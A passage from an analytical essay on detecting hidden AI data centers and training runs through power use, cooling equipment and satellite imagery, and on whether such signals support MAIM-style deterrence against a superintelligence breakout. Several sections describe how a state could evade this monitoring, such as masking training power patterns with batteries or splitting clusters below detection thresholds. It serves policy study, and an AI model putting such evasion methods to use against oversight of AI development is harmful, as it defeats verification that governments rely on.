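Power reveals even less about a data center's users. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus, which xAI had built for itself. In an image from June 15, Epoch AI found no major change to the data center since February, only some solar panels beside it. Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Such agreements are often secret, and even a perfect measurement of the site's power would not show how the companies divided it.

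Training is also hard to distinguish from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines several possible clues, including the jump in power use when thousands of chips start a training run together, which Meta saw when training Llama 3.1. Inference has a different pattern, because chips draw more power while processing a user's request than while generating the answer.

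These changes take place in seconds or less, so a satellite photograph would not capture them. A rival would need access to the site's electricity meters or to sensors nearby, and the operator could still disguise a training run. It could start the servers gradually to avoid a sudden jump in power use, or make training less efficient so that its power use looked more like that of inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this might add around 20 percent to the cost, which a government could easily afford.

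Inspectors could make power readings more useful by first watching the operator run its normal work, checking the code, and recording the power use and network traffic. If later readings looked different, they could ask to see the code again. But this requires the state's cooperation. Without it, a government could switch a data center from serving users to training a model, as it might in the first weeks of a breakout, and the change could go unnoticed because the cooling equipment and substations would look the same.

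## Detection studies: how large a hidden site could be

The estimates for Abilene, Colossus and Horinger all started from sites the analysts already knew about. To find an unreported site, an analyst has to search a whole country and decide which buildings to inspect more closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before the usual methods stop finding it.

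Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, consider a treaty that limits AI development. Inspectors would have to watch the chips in declared data centers, track new chips from the factory and find any undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips would be the first of these tasks to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. A rival worried about a breakout would depend on that search even more if there were no treaty or inspectors.

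### From 100,000 chips to 100

Satellite searches rely mainly on spotting cooling equipment. The table shows how this equipment changes as a site shrinks, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100, as Koopmanschap and Barten do.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Same types as at 10 MW, but far more of it | – |
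| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who probably missed many corporate and Chinese data centers. They made no estimate for 1 MW, so that row gives only the limits implied by the rows above and below.

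The turning point is near 10 MW because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are only economical above about 5 to 10 MW. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small seldom have such equipment. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same type of chiller as a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

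In a country with millions of commercial buildings, 3 percent could mean 100,000 or more with cooling towers, so an analyst would need other clues to get a usable list. One clue is that the towers for a 10 MW site stand on the ground in tall rows, while many ordinary buildings have small units on the roof.

Amazon's data centers often have no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes one such campus with about 1 GW of IT power. A campus that large is conspicuous anyway, but a 10 or 20 MW building of the same design might not be.

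Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but they also photograph only the outside of a building. A state can close its airspace to them, while satellites can pass overhead without its permission.

### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The practical evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program sorts pictures into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

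The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to work anywhere in that range. The cooling-tower argument makes 10 MW a reasonable guess, but the test does not establish it.

Four sites are also a very small sample. A program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the program recognized, and its perfect score on them means little without that number. A program that misses one site in ten on average would still get a perfect score about 35 percent of the time if there were ten sites, but only about 4 percent of the time if there were 30.

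They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. If an agency checked a million buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

Clymer could only test the program on data centers whose locations were known, and their owners had probably made no effort to hide them. The test is decent evidence that software can recognize an ordinary large data center from above, but weak evidence that it can recognize one a government wants to keep secret.

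Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis. They add that it isn't a lower limit, because more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have better methods. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

### What a data center looks like in electricity records

A second way to find a data center is by its electricity use. Offices and shops use much more power during the day than at night. A large office complex might draw 10 MW in the afternoon and 3 MW at midnight, while a busy data center would draw close to 10 MW at both times. In hourly meter readings, the data center appears as a nearly flat line.

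Many other customers also draw steady power around the clock, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centers because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their average capacity of 75 MW is enough to run 50,000 or more H100s, and the largest mines reach 500 MW.

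Thermal images would not settle whether a site is a bitcoin mine or an AI data center, because the two give off about the same heat when they use the same power. The example image from SatVu (2025) was of a bitcoin mine.

Hourly readings also average out the sudden swings typical of a training run. An analyst with a complete list of flat loads above 10 MW would therefore have to check each one by other means. That might be practical for several hundred sites, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would produce millions of candidates in the United States alone.

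Obtaining the list is difficult because it depends on readings held by utilities and grid operators. A government can ask its own utilities for these readings, but it can't expect the same help from a rival's, least of all from state-owned ones like China's. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a government could obtain a rival's grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The paper says rough measurements would probably reveal only large violations.

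Detection studies take their precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and concluded that some of the growth figures were too high. That method works for a whole economy, but a data center using 130 MW would account for only about 0.03 percent of average American load and 0.01 percent of China's. Even though Charles Reeves knew where the Urals enrichment plant was, his estimate of its power use had a margin of error of 150 MW.

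A rival would need readings from individual substations or customers, and even those would miss power generated on site. Some ordinary commercial data centers already generate their own power. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four with on-site generation, totaling 2 GW, built in 18 months. Power stations of that size are easy to see in satellite images, which can make up for some of what grid records leave out.

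Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the two methods work well together because their errors are independent. If each missed 30 percent of sites, only 9 percent would escape both. But the errors are likely to be independent only for ordinary sites. A government that tried to defeat one method would probably plan for the other too, and the combined miss rate would then be closer to 30 percent.

Other technical methods are better for confirming a suspected site than for searching a whole country. Sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even when the equipment is underground, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because most of a training run's communication stays inside the data center.

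### Sites that a state tries to hide

The sizes given so far assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide one, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They consider the upper end difficult to conceal and describe the whole range as very uncertain. The range is a judgment about detection methods, since nobody has tested them by having one team hide a data center and another look for it.

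The upper end would have been a very large site in mid-2024, when the world's leading data centers had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Epoch AI.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which a large naval reactor could supply. A state with a nuclear navy therefore already knows how to build compact power sources of roughly the right size. For such a state, the absence of a large new grid connection is weaker evidence that no hidden site of this size exists, though this doesn't make a secret reactor likely.

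Scher and Thiergart also think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips. Scaled down from their figure for 100,000 chips, such a cluster would draw about 6.5 MW, below the 10 MW turning point. They point out that 20 of these clusters could do the work of one site with 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it. The size of the smallest detectable site therefore doesn't limit a state's total computing power.

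The number of missing chips gives a better limit. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and one state would have to own every missing chip to reach it.

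Smuggling records suggest that the limit is about right. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. So several times the 100,000 chips needed for the largest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's range can escape official records. This doesn't mean that China has a secret data center with that many chips, because private companies may have bought most of them for ordinary work in many different places.

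The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has tried to estimate how much computing China could divert before a treaty with the United States took effect. According to a reader who quotes the result in the comments on the project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), if China started a year early, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At the current count of 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

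The project's own median is much higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its scenario takes place when the world has far more chips. It also doesn't allow for the chance that the United States finds the hidden project later. Members of the team disagreed about the subject while writing and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

### A hidden site and a leading training run in 2026

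Suppose the largest training run in late 2026 lasts 100 days and draws 0.5 GW, which is within the range that EPRI's forecast implies. If it uses Blackwell chips, its computing capacity equals that of about 480,000 H100s. The table compares this run with three hidden capacities, assuming 1.3 kW per H100.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power if all are H100s | Share of the leading run's computing capacity | Time to complete the same run |
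|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2% | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 21% | 16 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 GW | 208% | 7 weeks |

A site at the bottom of Koopmanschap and Barten's range could not compete. A site at the top could do the run in 16 months, but if a run would take more than 14 or 15 months, it is better to start it later. The run would also leave the site no capacity for experiments.

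A million chips would be enough, but they would need as much electricity as the largest known data centers, and a single site of that size would be very hard to hide. If a state spread the chips over ten or more sites, each could be small enough that searches couldn't rule it out, but the state would need more staff and equipment and face a greater risk of someone talking. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments protect and reward people who report undeclared sites. In one financial case in 2016, three whistleblowers shared $83 million.

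For now, a rival with good satellites can be fairly confident of noticing a new site that could train a leading model within a few months, but less confident of noticing a slower project or one spread over many places.

### Better chips and algorithms

The 10 MW turning point depends on heat, so it should stay about the same as chips improve. But the amount of computing a site can do below 10 MW will grow by about 40 percent a year if chips keep improving at the current rate.

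Algorithms are improving faster, at about threefold a year, and Scher and Thiergart's estimate is close to EPRI's. Together, the two trends cut the power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 4.2 a year. EPRI forecasts that the power used by the largest training run will grow 2.6-fold a year over the same period.

| | Power to match the leading model of late 2026 | Power of the largest run that year |
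|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 500 MW | 0.5 GW |
| Late 2027 | 120 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Late 2028 | 28 MW | 3.4 GW |
| Late 2029 | 7 MW | 8.8 GW |

If the danger lies in a particular level of ability, detection gets harder every year. By 2027, a 120 MW site would be enough to train a model as capable as the best of 2026, and by 2029 a site below the 10 MW turning point would be enough. Detection gets easier if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, because a hidden 130 MW site has about a quarter of the leading run's power in 2026 but would have only 1.5 percent in 2029.

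These are extrapolations, and the last figures in both columns are the least reliable. No developer has yet started building a site large enough for an 8.8 GW run, and algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate. Scher and Thiergart warn that algorithms could improve faster if AI systems take over more of the research. A hidden project would also have to learn about the new algorithms, which would be harder if companies stopped publishing them. If it had to keep its old chips, the fall from 500 MW to less than 10 MW would take about four years instead of three.

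Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as sites shrink, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. But tracking new chips from the factory would not locate the million or so chips that may already be missing.

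## Deterrence reasoning: whether power gives rivals a useful warning

MAIM requires a rival both to find a large new data center and to recognize that it is part of a breakout early enough to sabotage it.

Growth in electricity supply looks like a useful warning sign for rivals. A gigawatt of new supply takes months or years to build and is very hard to hide, and a rival can estimate its size from satellite images without the builder's consent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a large government AI project would be "easily observed by satellite". They also name power plants among the targets rivals might attack, as does Karl Mueller of RAND in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

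Hiding such a project would slow a state down a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building on the surface. At that rate, a site like Colossus 2, which reached 1 GW in 16 months, would take between four and almost seven years.

### How much warning a new site gives

Warning time is how long a rival has to act before a project reaches full power, counted from when the rival has noticed the first visible sign of the project and decided what to do.

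The table uses the construction dates of two real sites and assumes that the rival needs six months to respond, with three months to get clear images and identify the site and three to agree on a response. The six-month figure is invented, but it isn't especially slow. Charles Reeves took eight months to estimate the power supply of one Soviet enrichment plant, and the Iran negotiators wanted a year for an international response.

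| Project | First sign the rival recognizes | Months from sign to full power | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, whole site | Land clearing | 29 | 23 |
| Abilene, whole site | Chillers at the first building | 16 | 10 |
| Colossus 2, first gigawatt | Land clearing | 16 | 10 |
| Colossus 2, first gigawatt | Chillers | 10 | 4 |
| Existing computers switched to training | None | 0 | 0 |

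The rows that start from land clearing overstate the warning time, because cleared land could be used for almost anything. A rival that waited until it saw chillers would have 4 to 10 months. If it had agreed on a response in advance and needed two months to act instead of six, its warning time at Colossus 2 would rise from four months to eight.

Full power is also an imprecise end point for measuring the warning, because a state can start training in the first buildings while it finishes the others. Abilene's first building was fully running only three months after its chillers were in place, too soon for a rival that needed six months to decide. But the state still has to train its model once the computers are running, and a 100-day run would give the rival about three more months.

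Power use gives rivals almost no warning if a state switches computers it already has from serving users to training, because satellite images would show no change. Suppose the American government spent two months preparing and then finished a 10^28 FLOP training run in 25 days. Even if a spy reported the plan on its first day, a rival that needed six months to respond would still be deciding what to do when the model was finished. China would need about 170 days for the same run, so if it also spent two months preparing, a rival with an equally good spy could respond with between one and two months left before the run ended.

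### False alarms

Most new gigawatt sites serve ordinary customers, and a site built for a breakout could look identical. According to one chapter in the Perry World House collection, outside signals alone will probably not reveal whether a data center's work is civilian or military, or whether anyone authorized it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces. But AI has so many civilian and military uses that an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart might expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

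Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an idea of how little one new site should change a rival's mind. The numbers here are invented. A Chinese analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the United States has begun a breakout, and then sees a new gigawatt site. If there is a breakout, the chance of seeing at least one such site in a year is 98 percent. If there isn't, the chance is still 90 percent, because AI companies are building so many. The new estimate is:

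(0.05 × 0.98) ÷ (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 5.4 percent

The estimate hardly moves because the analyst would probably have seen a new site anyway.

The same site would be stronger evidence of a breakout in a country that rarely builds such sites. If the chance of seeing one were 80 percent with a breakout and 10 percent without, a rival's estimate of the chance of a breakout would rise from 5 to about 30 percent. But a rival that attacked at that estimate would hit an ordinary project about seven times out of ten.

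An analyst can learn more by counting new sites over a year than by reacting to each one. Suppose ordinary growth brings an average of four new gigawatt sites a year and a breakout would bring eight. If sites appear independently, seeing five in a year should lower the analyst's estimate of the probability of a breakout from 5 to 3 percent, while seeing ten should raise it to about 50 percent.

This works only if the analyst knows the normal rate. If ordinary growth brought six sites a year instead of four, the same ten sites would raise the estimate to only 11 percent. SynMax and SemiAnalysis, which both specialize in tracking data centers, disagree by almost as much about American construction in 2026.

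Other signs can mislead a rival too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud service. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that run consumer products. The AI Frontiers article expresses doubt that either government could make this distinction accurately and in time.

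### Recognizing training from a power meter

A rival with a meter near the site, or access to the utility's meter, could look for patterns in the site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether such patterns would reveal training. It models a site whose power use rises and falls about once a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each training step, then use about 30 percent less power while they exchange results.

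The evidence is still weak because the test used only simulated data. Measurements of whole data centers are proprietary, and the paper's model of inference has less support than its model of training. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, the pattern amounts to only a few watts out of about 370, because the chip doesn't have to wait for others.

An operator could also hide the pattern with batteries or capacitors that discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. At a site drawing 500 MW, a 30 percent drop is 150 MW, but it lasts less than half a second, so the equipment would have to store at most about 10 kilowatt-hours at a time, a third of what an average American household uses in a day. It would, however, have to absorb and release that energy very quickly. Many operators need such equipment anyway to protect their generators.

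Even a rival that could detect all AI training would still face false alarms. AI companies train models all the time, so detecting training would not show that a breakout was under way.

### Breakouts without new power

A rival can also miss a breakout because a state can train better models without using more electricity or visibly changing the substation. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a site with a constant 1 GW could after two years train a model that would have needed 9 GW at the start. If the owner also installed the latest chips, the site could train a model that would have needed about 18 GW.

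AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised financial markets and senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek attributed its low cost partly to better algorithms. The company built R1 on its V3 model, whose training used far too little power for a rival to notice. R1 wasn't a breakout, and DeepSeek published it openly, but foreign governments still failed to anticipate it.

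In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. The article predicts that the first superintelligence will leave no such physical trace and that governments will take time to accept that it exists.

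Uncertainty about which state is stronger could be dangerous even if nobody is attempting a breakout. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two states could therefore reach different conclusions about their relative strength and go to war, each expecting to win. Counting megawatts would reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but it wouldn't show how good each side's models are.

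### Does MAIM have an observable trigger?

Defenders of MAIM expect rivals to act before superintelligence exists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They call this an intelligence recursion. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the recursion starts, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

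Critics doubt that outsiders could tell when a state had crossed this line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible in time to respond, while AI development could advance in many small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same objection and adds that the recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

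Evidence about electricity does little to settle this dispute, because automated AI research could begin in a data center that had been running for a year, and its power supply would not have to change. Satellite images can help a rival judge which states have enough computers to attempt such research, but not whether any of them has started.

Abecassis also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections, a rival can't tell when to carry out the threat. Satellite estimates of power partly solve this problem because they don't require anyone's permission. They would help a rival choose which sites to ask about, though it would still need inspections to learn what the computers were doing.

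Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is a good answer to the worry that a racing state wouldn't know what to avoid. It is less help to the state making the threat, which would still have to decide whether a particular data center justified an attack. Unlike a destructive cyberattack, a recursion might have no effects that outsiders could see.

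The strongest warning about mistakes comes from a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

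Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to start with limited sabotage and explain what they object to, which would also make an early mistake less harmful. A state that responded by hardening its data centers and refusing to talk would confirm its rivals' suspicions. They may be right that MAIM doesn't create the problem, but a false alarm does more harm if states have already agreed that sabotage is the normal response, and the state attacked may not believe that the first attack will remain limited.

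Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no one country would gain control over the rest at a single moment. If so, getting a warning late would be much less dangerous, and rivals could use power data to follow long-term trends instead of looking for a trigger. Mazarr recommends better intelligence on foreign AI programs and mutual promises not to attack them.

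Delaney reviewed the arguments about MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and is fairly optimistic that China would see the danger in time. China has strong reasons to spy on American AI companies, which are not well protected, and progress would probably be gradual enough to follow. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. And even if Chinese leaders knew what the Americans had built, they could not tell from that how powerful the resulting AI would be.

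Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working. That would rise only to 36 percent even if China were certain to see the danger. These are one analyst's judgments, but they imply that better warning alone would not make MAIM likely to work.

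Mueller suggests that China might also not use a warning because it might prefer to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it. China's spies would then be more useful for stealing the technology than for planning an attack.

### A red line in megawatts

Abecassis suggests moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centers. Power would be far more useful for enforcing such a limit. Abecassis also says that a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and that others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

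A limit on data center power would be easy to communicate, and rivals could monitor it fairly well at large sites. It would be much worse at preventing a breakout. The United States already has enough computers for a 10^28 FLOP training run, so it could do one without building anything. A state could also stay below a limit of 5 GW per site by linking several 1 GW sites.

A limit on a country's total power use would close that loophole, but it would also restrict commercial growth, and companies would eventually reach it even without any plan for a breakout. In China, a limit on power might not restrict AI training, since data centers there can have more electricity than chips to use it.

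Any limit in megawatts would also have to be lowered repeatedly. The power needed to reach a given level of ability is falling by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so a 5 GW limit would have to fall to 1.2 GW after one year and about 280 MW after two to prevent training a model of the same ability. By then it would rule out many data centers that are already running. Abecassis acknowledges that an early red line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

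### Power compared with chips, staff and models

Rivals could track other indicators as well as power. AI Frontiers recommends tracking talent, energy, algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. The table compares power with three other indicators.

| Indicator | What it adds | When a rival could see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Location and rough size of new sites | Months or years before full power | Reveals neither the chips nor their purpose |
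| Chip purchases | Computing capacity | Often three or four months before use | Misses stockpiled and smuggled chips |
| Staff movements | A clue to the purpose | Possibly before construction | Has many innocent explanations |
| Model behavior | Actual ability | After training | A state can keep its best model secret |

Chip purchases are the better indicator for China because chips are its binding constraint. They would also show when a state was replacing old chips in existing buildings, which a satellite might miss. The Perry World House collection warns that tracking chips could get harder if China develops a separate supply chain. It adds that a company can use a data center in another country, so a chip's location does not always show who controls it.

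Researchers' movements and publications can reveal a project's purpose when its buildings do not. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A rival today might notice leading AI researchers leaving their companies at the same time or moving near a government site. A halt in publication would be a weaker sign now than it was then, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

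Learning more about a rival's staff would probably require spies, but as AI Frontiers points out, a spy who monitors a rival's progress may also be stealing its methods, and the rival may not be able to tell the difference. Watching power stations by satellite is less provocative because it doesn't reveal the rival's algorithms.

A finished model's behavior is the most direct evidence of its ability, but it comes too late to stop that model's training. Testing earlier models is only a rough substitute. According to Abecassis, even developers can't reliably predict how well their next model will do a particular task, and a model can improve considerably after its main training run.

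Users might provide the best warning that a state is switching existing computers to training. If the American government took over Colossus 2, Anthropic's customers would probably notice slower service or tighter limits before a satellite showed anything unusual. But an equipment failure or a sudden rise in demand could cause the same problems.

Several weak signs together can justify much more concern than any one of them. In the earlier example, one new site raised the Chinese analyst's estimate of the chance of a breakout from 5 to 5.4 percent. Suppose the analyst then learned that the site had no commercial customers, which was ten times as likely in a breakout as without one. The estimate would rise to 36 percent. If leading researchers had also disappeared from public view, which was five times as likely in a breakout, it would reach 74 percent.

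That calculation treats the signs as independent, which they might not be. A secret but limited military project could both lack commercial customers and recruit leading researchers. An analyst who counted these as separate evidence would be too confident that a breakout had begun.
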